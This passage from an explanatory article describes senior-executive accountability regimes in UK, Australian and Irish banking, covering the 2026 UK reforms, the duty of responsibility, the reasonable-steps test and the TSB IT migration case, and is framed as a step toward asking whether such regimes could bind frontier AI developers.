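# Individual accountability regimes for senior bank executives, and whether they could work for AI developers

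## Why regulators began naming responsible executives

An individual accountability regime requires a bank to tell its regulator which senior executive is responsible for each important part of its business. If customers lose money through a badly run mortgage arm, or a computer failure locks them out of their accounts, the regulator already knows whose job it was to prevent that. It can then fine that person or ban them from the industry, as well as punishing the bank. The UK has had such a regime since March 2016 and Australia since 2018, and Ireland phased one in from 2023.

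Lawmakers designed these regimes for banks in response to the 2008 financial crisis and the scandals that followed. Whether similar rules could bind the leaders of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) depends largely on why anyone expected naming responsible executives to change how bankers behave.

### Culture supervision

An earlier response to the crisis was culture supervision, in which a financial regulator directly examines how a firm's people behave, make decisions and treat risk. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began doing this in 2011, and a column on the economic policy site VoxEU describes it as the first supervisor in the world to target culture and behaviour as risk factors. According to the bank's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, examiners start with a board's decisions, leadership and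 communication. They then look for causes in group dynamics, such as whether everyone in the room can make themselves heard, and in mindset, meaning the beliefs that members take to be self-evident. The aim is to spot risky behaviour and press for change before it does damage.

The examiners study groups rather than individuals, most often an executive or supervisory board. They had carried out some 50 examinations by 2015, and De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) summarises what they later found at 19 banks. At one of these, risk management was high on the official agenda, but top managers gave attention only to commercial successes and took no notice when staff blocked business for being too risky. Employees inferred that commercial success mattered more. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and it would not show in the bank's accounts.

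An examiner can find all this out and still not know who should answer for the harm when it comes.

### Who paid for the scandals

Lenders around the world used LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, as a benchmark interest rate to price loans and other contracts. Banks submitted the figures behind it, and bankers with bonuses at stake manipulated those figures. UK banks had also mis-sold payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. The bill for compensating customers had reached £25 billion by around the end of 2015, according to the BBC's *Banking culture inquiry shelved by regulator FCA*.

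Major banks worldwide ran up more than $320 billion in conduct fines and costs between 2009 and 2016, according to an estimate cited by Allen (2018) in *Strengthening the link between seniority and accountability*, an article for the Bank of England. Allen also records the common complaint that few senior executives were held personally accountable. A bank's shareholders pay its fines, and the executive who ran the division at fault may have left years before the regulator imposes them. The legal scholar Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, doubts that such fines are much use as a remedy or an incentive to improve.

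In 2018 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial regulators, also argued that giving key responsibilities to identified individuals could help counter the idea that fines were just a cost of doing business. The argument appears in the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

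### The "accountability firewall"

In July 2012, after the LIBOR scandal, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie chaired it, and its ten members came from both Houses and included the Archbishop of Canterbury. The UK regime grew out of the commission's 2013 report, *Changing banking for good*, which still gives the best diagnosis of the problem.

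Executives had relied on two excuses. The first was that they didn't know about the misconduct because layers of management separated them from it. The Commission called this barrier an "accountability firewall". The second, used when an executive had clearly known, was that everyone had been party to the decision, so no single person was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

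The Commission thought senior executives' ignorance was sometimes deliberate. They understood that no one would punish them for problems they did not know about, so they had a reason not to look. On this view, the old arrangements rewarded executives for knowing less about the business, because asking awkward questions exposed them to blame that incurious colleagues avoided.

Regulators had struggled to build cases against senior bankers. Jones Day's *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks* (2013), a law firm's summary of the findings, lists the obstacles as collective decisions, complex structures and extensive delegation, which together led regulators to treat such cases as "too difficult". Another law firm, Shepherd and Wedderburn, adds matrix structures, in which an employee may report to both a product head and a country head. If a product goes wrong in one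 country, each boss can say the other was responsible.

The UK already had a system for vetting bankers, the Approved Persons Regime, which the Commission described as "a complex and confused mess". Regulators checked people before they took up a post but did little to define what each of them was responsible for in it. The system also covered too few people, and many of those involved in rigging LIBOR were outside it and beyond effective enforcement.

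The Commission instead proposed a "Senior Persons Regime". A bank would assign every key responsibility to a specific senior individual, who would formally accept it. Boards and committees could still make decisions and executives could still delegate tasks, but the assigned individual would remain responsible. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", the Commission concluded. It also insisted that the assignments reflect who actually held power inside the bank, presumably because its members could foresee banks giving the awkward responsibilities to somebody who lacked the authority to carry them out.

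Besides the naming of responsible executives, the Commission wanted enforceable conduct rules for a much wider group of staff, bonuses deferred for up to ten years in many cases, and a criminal offence of reckless misconduct. It warned that no single change would be enough. The UK government endorsed its main findings, and Parliament passed the legislation in December 2013.

The Commission's report is the judgement of a political inquiry that heard a great many witnesses. It is convincing on what executives said in their own defence and on how rarely anyone disciplined them, but it could not test whether a named executive would have behaved better. The regulator's own slowness to act may also help explain the shortage of cases. The Commission accused the Financial Services Authority, which the FCA and PRA replaced, of "dilatoriness" in reforming a system it knew to be weak. A record of who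 was responsible for what helps a regulator that wants to bring cases much more than it helps a reluctant one.

### Why a name should change conduct

The theory behind the regimes is that an executive whom the bank has named in advance as responsible will take more care, knowing they cannot pass the blame to a committee. This should in turn influence how subordinates behave, because people notice what their boss cares about.

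The claim about blame is the most solid because it depends mostly on legal design. Under the old system, an investigator had to reconstruct, years later, who had been in charge. Once the bank has named someone in writing beforehand, that person can no longer answer "we all decided it", because it was their job to see that the decision was sound. In all three countries, they can still defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps, meaning what someone in their position could reasonably be expected to do. That defence requires them to show what they did, rather than how little they knew.

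Naming responsible executives should make them more careful, because they no longer benefit from not knowing about problems. An executive who will have to answer for a division has a reason to ask why its profits are so volatile, to check on the people they delegate to, and to want bad news early. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the executive thinks punishment is and how large the penalty seems relative to a senior banker's pay. If nobody enforces the regime, incentives could remain roughly as the Commission found them.

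Naming a responsible executive can also encourage greater care without relying on fear. The Prudential Regulation Authority regards naming mainly as a tool for everyday supervision. After meetings with a bank, its supervisors increasingly write to ask which senior manager is responsible for a particular risk. In 2018 Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, described this as asking who is "on the hook" for each of the regulator's priorities. A problem that belongs to a whole board can stay on the agenda for months, and making one person responsible may be enough to get it addressed, even if that person never expects to be investigated.

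The claim about subordinates is the least certain. According to Hickman, the UK regime assumes that making senior managers more accountable will improve the "tone from the top", and culture with it. The Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability* likewise presents allocating responsibilities as a way to support cultural change at all levels of a firm. If misconduct mostly comes from poor culture, as an Australian Royal Commission concluded in 2019, then naming executives will prevent much of it only if doing so also changes how the people below them behave.

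The Dutch examinations give some reason to think that it can. Employees do watch their senior managers. De Nederlandsche Bank found that staff at about half of the 19 banks saw them as role models, while staff at the rest saw little to imitate. But staff noticed what managers rewarded and whether the rules applied to managers too. At the bank that celebrated only its commercial successes, a document naming the executive in charge of risk would have made little difference to what employees concluded. An executive might also respond to personal liability by demanding more sign-offs and paperwork, which subordinates would then learn to produce.

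### Ownership and diagnosis

Naming executives and supervising culture seem to complement each other. A culture examination helps identify problems, especially in how a group works, and naming establishes who is responsible for them. De Nederlandsche Bank found that at about half of the banks in its review, control functions such as risk and compliance were not involved enough in decisions, often because they joined too late to challenge them. Such a bank could have a faultless organisation chart, with a chief risk officer in place and every duty assigned. An examiner would have to watch how decisions get made to see that the chief risk officer learns of them too late. The regulator could then require the named executive to fix the problem.

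Culture examinations and personal cases against executives could also interfere with each other. The examinations depend on candour, since directors have to talk about who dominates meetings and which subjects the board avoids. An executive who thinks the same regulator may later bring a case against them has good reason to say less.

They can also lead to different explanations of the same event. An examiner may trace a failure to the habits of a whole board, which no one member caused, but an enforcement case must have a defendant. The Commission argued that when regulators punish only a few individuals, they feed the myth that scandals are the work of a few "rotten apples" and draw attention away from deeper failings. It was criticizing sanctions that did not reach the people at the top, but a case against one named executive could have the same effect if everyone else treated the matter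 as closed.

Individual accountability could strengthen or weaken scrutiny by boards. The Dutch examiners found directors who valued unanimity so much that they watered down proposals to get it. A director who is personally liable has a reason to dissent. But colleagues may stop thinking about a subject once someone else is responsible for it. Some directors feared that the UK regime would create two-tier boards, split between members with and without named roles, though the Prudential Regulation Authority had seen no such trend by 2020.

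A regulator with limited staff may be tempted to treat individual accountability rules as a replacement for reviewing culture across banks. In December 2015, less than three months before the UK regime began, the FCA dropped a review of bank culture that was to look at pay, promotion and how firms handled staff concerns. In its response to a freedom of information request, FCA (2016), it said that it had stopped after an initial phase and that no draft report existed. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA responds to FOIA on decision to cease work on banking culture* (2016) lists among its reasons similar work by the industry-funded Banking Standards Board and efforts already under way at many firms. The FCA also noted the coming senior managers regime. The BBC reported that critics suspected a political decision to go easier on the banks, and that the Treasury denied any part in one. The FCA said it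 would instead work on culture with firms individually. It is hard to tell from this how much the new regime displaced the review, but the FCA evidently thought their purposes overlapped.

### Three national regimes

The UK first applied its regime to banks and later widened it, according to the timeline in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. Australia replaced its first regime with a broader one. Ireland introduced its regime after the tracker mortgage scandal, in which lenders wrongly denied customers the low interest rates they were due under their contracts. Hong Kong and Singapore have adopted related schemes.

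| Country | Regulators | Regime | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) | Banks March 2016; insurers December 2018; most other financial firms December 2019 |
| Australia | Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA); Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), then Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) | BEAR 2018; FAR for banks March 2024, for insurers and pension trustees March 2025 |
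| Ireland | Central Bank of Ireland | Individual Accountability Framework (IAF), which includes the Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) | Law and first conduct standards 2023; SEAR for executives July 2024, for non-executive directors July 2025 |

The UK is now loosening its accountability regime. In October 2026, regulators proposed a large cut in the number of roles that face enhanced checks (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026). The FCA would also scrap certification, the yearly check that firms must make on the fitness of important staff below the top tier (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026). The euro area is also taking a gentler approach to supervising bank culture. The European Central Bank will replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report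 limited to good practices, planned for early 2027 (ECB, 2026).

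## How the UK regime assigns and records responsibility

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) divides a bank's staff into three tiers. Senior managers run the bank, and each has needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The next tier covers staff who could still do serious harm, such as traders and mortgage advisers, and the bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. Most other employees only have to follow basic conduct rules.

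The regulators loosened parts of this system in April 2026. In October they proposed to abolish the yearly certificates and to stop approving some senior managers in advance.

### Functions and prescribed responsibilities

The top tier starts with a list of jobs, which the regulators call senior management functions. Each job has a number, such as SMF1 for the chief executive and SMF4 for the chief risk officer. The list also includes the chair of the board, so it isn't limited to executives.

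Two functions help stop a bank from getting around a list of job titles by giving the real power to someone who holds none of them. SMF18 covers a person who has overall responsibility for an area of the business but holds no other function. The FCA expects this to be the most senior individual reporting to the board (*Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review*, 2026). SMF7 covers people elsewhere in the same corporate group, such as an executive at a foreign parent company, who have significant influence over the UK bank.

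According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), some firms had wrongly concluded that they alone could decide whether anyone at the parent company counted as an SMF7. The PRA says it can identify such a person itself, though it expects to do so only in exceptional cases. Five respondents to its consultation objected, mostly because they thought this would make the UK less competitive. In April 2026 the PRA also extended SMF7 to a bank's controllers (broadly, its large shareholders) if they have significant influence over its day-to-day management. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted responsibility to follow actual power, and SMF7 is probably the regime's most direct attempt at that.

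The regulators also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, and a bank must assign each one to a senior manager. One is countering financial crime, another is running the certification system, and others concern the bank's culture. The holder should be the most senior employee or officer who manages that area. Since April 2026 the FCA has also published guidance on which functions best suit each responsibility and which pairings a firm would find harder to justify.

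### Statements and the map

Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that records what that person is responsible for. The bank sends it to the regulator with the application for approval and revises it when those responsibilities change. The forms still cause some confusion after ten years. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that many firms aren't entirely clear how "other" responsibilities differ from "overall" ones.

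The bank must also keep a management responsibilities map for the whole firm, showing how it has divided responsibilities among its senior managers and who reports to whom. Each statement describes only one executive's role, so a supervisor needs the map to see whether the statements together cover the bank.

Both documents must be up to date "at all times". One respondent asked the PRA to delete those words, but the PRA refused. The requirement matters because these records are useful mainly if they were written before anything went wrong. An executive who accepts responsibility for a large area of the business may see it as a promotion. If the bank could revise its records after a scandal, the same executive would have good reason to want them to show a smaller area.

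### Approval, references and handover

Before appointing a senior manager, a bank must check that the candidate is "fit and proper", which broadly means honest, competent and financially sound. It then applies to the regulators, who assess the candidate themselves. They have three months by law but usually take less. The PRA cut its median time from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. The FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months, the limit the government now wants to set in law. Firms still complained to the FCA that the forms were too long and required too many documents of little value.

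The bank must also ask the candidate's past employers for regulatory references, which normally go back six years. These are meant to stop people from hiding past misconduct when they change jobs. People can get round them by resigning before an internal investigation finishes, so new guidance from both regulators tells firms to consider mentioning an unfinished investigation if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the misconduct took place. Two respondents told the PRA that this might break employment law. The PRA replied that firms would still have to respect their legal duties, so a cautious former employer still has a good reason not to mention the investigation. The FCA also now expects firms to provide references within four weeks rather than six.

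When a senior manager leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to give their successor the information they need to do the job. The departing manager often writes a handover note. Without one, the successor could plausibly claim not to have known about a problem that had long worried their predecessor.

### Certified staff and conduct rules

The FCA said in *Strengthening accountability in banking* (2015) that the new rules would focus on senior management while aiming for good conduct at all levels. The two lower tiers serve the second aim and address the Commission's complaint that the old system covered too few people.

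HM Treasury's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), describes certified staff as those below the top tier whose work could seriously harm the bank or its customers. The bank, rather than a regulator, decides whether they are fit and proper, issues their certificates and repeats the assessment every year. A senior manager holds the prescribed responsibility for this process, so a named executive would be accountable if the bank certified people carelessly.

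Many firms told the Treasury that they carry out thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate itself is a formality that adds little to what they already record. A small minority disagreed, arguing that certification reinforces a culture of accountability below the senior managers. Nobody seems to have tested which view is right, and most respondents were the firms that bear the cost of certification, or their trade associations.

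The conduct rules apply to nearly everyone except ancillary staff, such as cleaners and receptionists. They require employees to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with the regulators. Senior managers have additional duties, such as taking reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation, and disclosing anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear about. Firms must train their staff in the rules and tell the regulator when a breach leads to disciplinary action.

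### A worked example

Suppose a mid-sized bank pays an outside company to screen its customers' payments for signs of money laundering. The chief risk officer holds the prescribed responsibility for financial crime. The chief finance officer oversees outsourcing, because supplier contracts go through the finance department. The chief operations officer is responsible for IT.

One day an update stops the supplier's software from checking payments made through the bank's mobile app. The chief risk officer's statement covers policies on financial crime, the chief finance officer's covers contracts with suppliers, and the chief operations officer's covers the bank's own systems. The statements are accurate, but they leave a gap because none of them makes anyone responsible for checking that the supplier's software works. As a result, the fault could last for months.

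The FCA's investigation will probably start with the chief risk officer, who holds the prescribed responsibility. But the chief risk officer can reply that the policy was sound and that the failure lay in a system they did not run. The other two executives can point to their own statements. This is the same "accountability firewall" that the Commission described, but executives can now cite the bank's own documents in their defence.

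The bank might respond by making both the chief risk officer and the chief operations officer responsible for "financial crime systems". Because their responsibilities overlap, each may assume that the other is testing the software. They may also disagree about how many payments it should flag, since the chief risk officer would like it to flag more and the chief operations officer has to deal with the customers whose payments it holds up. Neither has the final say. If the software fails again, each can blame the other, the excuse that the Commission compared to "Murder on the Orient Express".

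A better allocation would separate the tasks. The chief operations officer could be responsible for making sure the software works as intended, including by testing it regularly. The chief risk officer could be responsible for deciding what it should flag and for telling the board if it misses too much. The chief finance officer would remain responsible only for the commercial terms of the contract. Each statement would set out where that person's responsibility ends, and the map would show who takes over.

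The regulators require every prescribed responsibility to have an owner, but they allow some sharing. Two people who share a job may hold a responsibility together, for instance, and the FCA issued guidance in April 2026 on when a firm may split one. A bank may not divide a responsibility so vaguely that no one can tell who should have acted.

The missing task in this example would not stand out in any one of the three statements, because each describes only what its holder does. To find it, somebody has to compare the statements with the map and with how the bank actually screens a payment.

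The lower tiers would cover the people who do the daily work. The manager of the team that reviews suspicious payments might need a certificate. An analyst who closed cases without reading them would break the conduct rule on skill, care and diligence, even if all three executives had done their jobs properly.

### What changed in April 2026

The reforms began in July 2025, when the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA opened consultations. The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. They split the work into two phases because Parliament had written much of the regime into law and the regulators could change only their own rules. Most of Phase 1 took effect on 24 April 2026.

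The main change was to the 12-week rule, which lets a bank cover a temporary or unforeseen vacancy with someone the regulators have not approved. The bank now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a candidate, rather than 12 weeks to find one, apply and get a decision, and the stand-in can stay until the regulators decide. Because they have up to three months to do so, an unapproved person could do a senior manager's job for almost six months.

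The regulators offset this by applying the senior manager conduct rules to stand-ins. Three respondents argued that banks should then be able to give stand-ins prescribed responsibilities, but the PRA did not change this. Several firms wanted the 12 weeks extended to about 26. The PRA refused because a longer period might come to seem normal and weaken banks' planning for departures. It also warned that gaps in accountability from unfilled roles could threaten its aim of keeping firms safe and sound.

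The other significant change lets banks wait up to six months to send in revised statements and maps, which they used to submit as changes occurred. The regulators originally proposed that banks still submit every version from that period, but agreed to accept only the latest after firms objected.

Batching the updates saves firms some work, though perhaps not much, since they must still keep their own full records. Some respondents warned the FCA that it could lead to missed deadlines and to statements that no longer matched the map. Batching could also make the regulator's files less complete. If responsibility for IT passed from one executive to a second and then to a third within six months, the files might never show that the second had held it. An investigator could still find the second executive's name in the bank's records, but only if the bank had kept them properly.

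The rest of Phase 1 was mostly administrative. For example, criminal record checks are now valid for six months instead of three, and staff with overlapping certified roles no longer need a separate certificate for each. The certificate change, in force since July, removed roughly 15% of certification roles.

### The October 2026 proposals

The regulators published their Phase 2 proposals on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the main proposals would end formal yearly certification for these people, who perform about 261,000 certified functions. Firms would still have to check that relevant employees were competent and suitable.

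Under the proposal, the regulators would also hear less about misconduct. For most staff below senior manager, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in dismissal or a final written warning, and would have up to 14 months to do so. Firms had complained to the Treasury that they were reporting trivial matters and did not know how the regulators used the information. The complaint is reasonable, but the regulator might never learn of a run of minor breaches on one trading desk, which an examiner of bank culture would want to see.

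For some senior management functions, a bank would vet the candidate itself and then notify the regulator of the appointment, instead of seeking approval. This would apply to banks and other firms that both regulators supervise, and to the largest or most complex of those that only the FCA supervises. The person appointed would still be a senior manager, bound by the same conduct rules and liable to the same penalties. Simmons & Simmons had suggested in July that SMF18 would be well suited to notification because it had become something of a catch-all. But SMF18 also covers powerful people whom the other functions miss, and a regulator might particularly want to assess them before they are appointed.

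These changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026, which the government introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May. According to Simmons & Simmons, it is largely an enabling bill. It would remove three things from statute and let the regulators decide what to put in their own rules: certification, the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities, and the duty to report conduct breaches. It would also let the regulators choose which senior roles need only notification instead of approval, based on the type of work, the firm or the person's previous approvals. A bank could not opt for approval where notification was available.

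The Bill had reached committee stage in the Lords by July, when Simmons & Simmons thought it could become law by the end of the year, though political changes might delay it. It had not yet passed on 4 November, when Salem and Borley (2026) argued for it in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*. The regulators' consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to issue final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second half, if Parliament has passed the Bill by then. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurance firms at Lloyd's of London, has called for faster implementation, Recamara reports.

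### Concerns about weaker vetting

Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports some lawyers' warning that notification, by leaving appointments to companies, could make it easier for the wrong people to get senior jobs. A minority of respondents had raised similar concerns with the Treasury, fearing that standards would vary between firms and that a bank might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group headquarters. They also pointed out that the regulators would lose an outside view of each candidate and know less about turnover in senior jobs.

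The FCA accepts part of this. According to EconoTimes, it says that reduced oversight could raise risk by leaving the regulators with less information and fewer tools for preventing harm. It regards firms' continuing duty to vet candidates and the accountability of senior managers as safeguards. The government adds that the regulators will be able to require approval at particular firms and to intervene after an appointment if concerns arise.

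Most of these safeguards work only once the person is in the job, and the bank doing the vetting has usually already decided that it wants the candidate. The argument about delay is weaker than it was in 2025, because the PRA now takes about four weeks over a typical case. The stronger argument for notification is that regulators could spend their time on the roles that matter most. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on which roles they choose, and on whether senior managers believe that the regulators will act against them afterwards.

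The pre-2016 system had many checks on people but defined few of their responsibilities. The current proposals would reduce the checks and keep responsibilities defined, but Parliament would leave more of the definitions to the regulators' own rules, which they can change without a new law. Some respondents told the Treasury that the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities helps stop firms from diluting them. The government still decided to repeal the detailed provisions, arguing that the regulators could find a less burdensome way to keep responsibilities clear.

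## The duty of responsibility and the test of reasonable steps

Even after a bank has recorded who is responsible for what, a regulator that wants to punish one of those people has to show that they did something wrong. The main tool Parliament created for this is the duty of responsibility, which lets regulators punish a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Much of a case is therefore likely to depend on what the manager could reasonably have done.

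### What the regulator must prove

The duty applies only to someone who was a senior manager at the relevant time, which is usually easy to establish. The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) sets out three further elements:

- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- The senior manager was responsible, at that time, for managing an activity in which the breach occurred.
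- The manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in their position to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

The regulator has to prove every element, including the last, as the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) confirms.

The bank's breach does not have to be serious. The PRA declined to set a minimum level of seriousness, but it can act only if it thinks a penalty is appropriate in all the circumstances, and it can consider how serious the breach was when deciding that. A court or tribunal ruling against the bank does not bind a manager who was not a party to the case, so that manager can still argue that the bank broke no rule.

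Whether an executive was responsible for a task is a question of fact. The statement of responsibilities and the bank's map are evidence, but regulators may look beyond them, so a bank can't protect a powerful executive by leaving a task out of the paperwork. Executives who share a job are each accountable, in principle, for all of it. In the PRA's example, two equal co-heads run a wholesale banking division, one concentrating on equities and the other on bonds, currencies and commodities. If the breach happens on the equities side, the PRA may take account of who was looking after what.

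In the same example, the PRA says that either co-head "may be asked to demonstrate that they took reasonable steps". The regulator still bears the burden of proof, but an executive who declines to explain what they did is probably taking a risk.

The duty also covers a manager's own part in a collective decision, as long as the decision falls within their responsibilities. This is meant to counter the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, that no individual is to blame because everyone took part. The duty also extends to continuing breaches, so a new manager who inherits a problem can be liable for leaving it alone.

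### The dropped presumption of responsibility

Parliament's 2013 legislation originally put the burden of proof on the manager. If the bank broke a rule, the responsible senior manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. This was called the "presumption of responsibility", and in 2015 the PRA consulted on how to apply it.

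The government announced in October 2015 that it would replace the presumption with the duty of responsibility. The new duty took effect on 10 May 2016, about two months after the rest of the regime, and the presumption never came into force.

Opponents called the reversed burden of proof a "presumption of guilt", according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Building Societies Association, a trade body, argued in its *Bank of England Strengthening Accountability Brief* that the reversal was an unfair procedural device, because English law has long placed the burden on the prosecution or the claimant. It also blamed the past lack of accountability mainly on firms' failure to allocate responsibilities, which the new regime was going to fix anyway.

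Mondaq's *Individual accountability* records a further, practical concern that the presumption would put some people off senior jobs and lead those who still took them to demand more pay or insurance to cover the risk. But it also notes that Germany already had a similar presumption and had successfully taken action against executives under it.

The best argument for the presumption is probably that an executive knows which reports they read and which questions they asked, whereas an investigator has to reconstruct this from emails and minutes. Reversing the burden of proof would have made it easier to bring cases that regulators used to consider too difficult.

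The government announced the change in the same month that it set out plans to extend the regime from banks to all authorised financial firms. Many of these firms are small, and the presumption would have seemed harsher on someone running a small advice firm than on the head of a global bank. That may have counted against it, along with the banks' objections.

Dropping the presumption did not lower the standard of behaviour, since the test was reasonable steps in both versions. The change matters most when the evidence is thin, because a gap in the record now weakens the regulator's case rather than the manager's. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) expected the new statements of responsibilities to make it hard for anyone to deny responsibility, so that cases would focus on reasonable steps. If that is right, the regulators kept much of the help they needed even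 without the presumption.

### Conduct rules and the criminal offence

The duty of responsibility is one of three grounds on which regulators can discipline a senior manager, and regulators can combine these grounds. There is also a criminal offence.

| Route | Whom it covers | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of responsibility | Senior managers | The bank broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
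| Conduct rules | Most staff, with extra rules for senior managers | The person broke a conduct rule and was personally culpable |
| Knowing concern | Senior managers, other employees and directors | The person was knowingly involved in the bank's breach |
| Criminal offence | Senior managers | A reckless decision caused the bank to fail |

The conduct rules overlap heavily with the duty. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their area compliant. Rule 3 requires them to delegate to an appropriate person and to oversee that person effectively. According to the PRA, someone breaks a conduct rule only if they acted deliberately or if their conduct fell below what was reasonable in all the circumstances.

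A regulator using the conduct rules has to show only that the individual fell short, without separately proving that the bank committed a breach. This makes the conduct rules simpler to use in some cases, even though the central question about reasonable steps is nearly the same as under the duty of responsibility.

The conduct rules now also cover people who stand in for senior managers without regulatory approval. The duty does not apply to these stand-ins, because the statute defines a senior manager as someone with that approval. One respondent told the PRA that it was unreasonable to judge stand-ins by the same standard as permanent appointees. The PRA replied that it already considers how long someone has been in the role and how much time they had to act.

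The criminal offence is much narrower. It came into force with the rest of the regime in March 2016 and applies only if a bank fails. Prosecutors would have to prove that a senior manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to try to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. They would also have to prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect, and that the decision caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

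No one appears to have been prosecuted so far. Even after a collapse, the offence could be hard to prove, because banks tend to fail for several reasons and a jury would have to be sure that one decision caused the failure.

### How regulators judge reasonable steps

The PRA compares what the manager did with what it thinks a senior manager in that position could reasonably have done. Its guidance lists these considerations:

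- the size, scale and complexity of the bank
- what the manager knew or ought to have known, given their time in the job and the handover they received
- the expertise they had or ought to have had
- what else they could have done, and how quickly
- their actual responsibilities, and how these fitted with those of other senior managers
- whether they delegated anything, and how well they arranged, managed and monitored this
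- the wider circumstances, including whether they had set their priorities on the basis of a proper risk assessment

The words "ought to" deal with the excuse that the Commission called the accountability firewall. An executive who knew nothing about a problem may still be at fault if a competent person in the same job would have known. For example, the PRA says that if part of the business is unusually profitable, or its profits are particularly volatile, the manager should ask for an explanation and test it if it is implausible.

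The PRA also gives examples of steps that may count in a manager's favour, such as reviewing a business area on taking it over, questioning information from staff, following up on issues, getting expert advice, and making sure that risk and control staff have enough resources. It may look at minutes, emails and phone recordings as evidence, so managers have a reason to keep records.

The PRA says that its examples are neither minimum standards nor "safe harbours", so following them does not guarantee that a manager is safe from enforcement. It also says that it does not intend to judge people with hindsight. That is difficult to avoid, since an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, when the warning signs are easier to see. The FCA also avoided setting a fixed standard when one respondent to its consultation asked it to drop the expectation that departing managers ensure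 an orderly handover, because many leave on bad terms. It kept the expectation, adding that what is reasonable would vary from case to case.

The PRA's case against Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, shows how much the assessment can depend on the individual. According to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* (2024), Hunter had at various times also performed some or all of the duties of the chief risk officer and chief finance officer. The PRA considered that he had recently been chief executive and chief risk officer at another bank, that he knew Wyelands' risk systems, and that he had been closely involved in negotiating the transactions at issue. Each of these raised the standard he had to meet. A less experienced executive who was less involved in the deals might have had a better defence, although the "ought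 to have known" test limits how much being less involved helps.

### The TSB migration

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) against Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the retail bank TSB, is the fullest published account of how a UK regulator applies the test to delegation.

TSB had about 5.2 million customers. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, and the plan was to move TSB to a new UK version of Sabadell's platform. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build, test and then operate the platform. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with whom TSB had no direct contracts for this work.

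Before he joined TSB in October 2015, Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he was overseeing a supplier he used to run. His responsibilities were well documented. His statement of responsibilities covered IT and the management of the migration. He and another senior manager shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules, but they had divided it clearly, and Abarca was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability and harm customers.

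TSB had warnings before the migration. It had moved a few services to the new platform early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and these had problems. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects behind the problems and that recovery had been too slow. That month the chief risk officer told the board that TSB still could not understand the full risks of SABIS's service, including those from SABIS's subcontractors. Abarca was instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, but TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS was capable of doing the job.

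On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent Abarca a letter in response to a request for "comfort" about the platform. It wrote that some tests were unfinished but that it did not expect them to cause concern, and that three of its four most important subcontractors had confirmed in writing that they were ready. SABIS had asked for those confirmations only the day before. The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April, and three of the four confirmations had caveats about outstanding tasks or tests.

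Abarca then gave the board a written attestation, dated 17 April, that SABIS was prepared. He covered this in one paragraph, at the end of which he stated that he was satisfied the supplier's confirmation "can be relied upon". The board received a 972-page memo on the migration, but its papers did not include SABIS's letter. Five days earlier, TSB had given up its option to keep using a copy of the Lloyds system.

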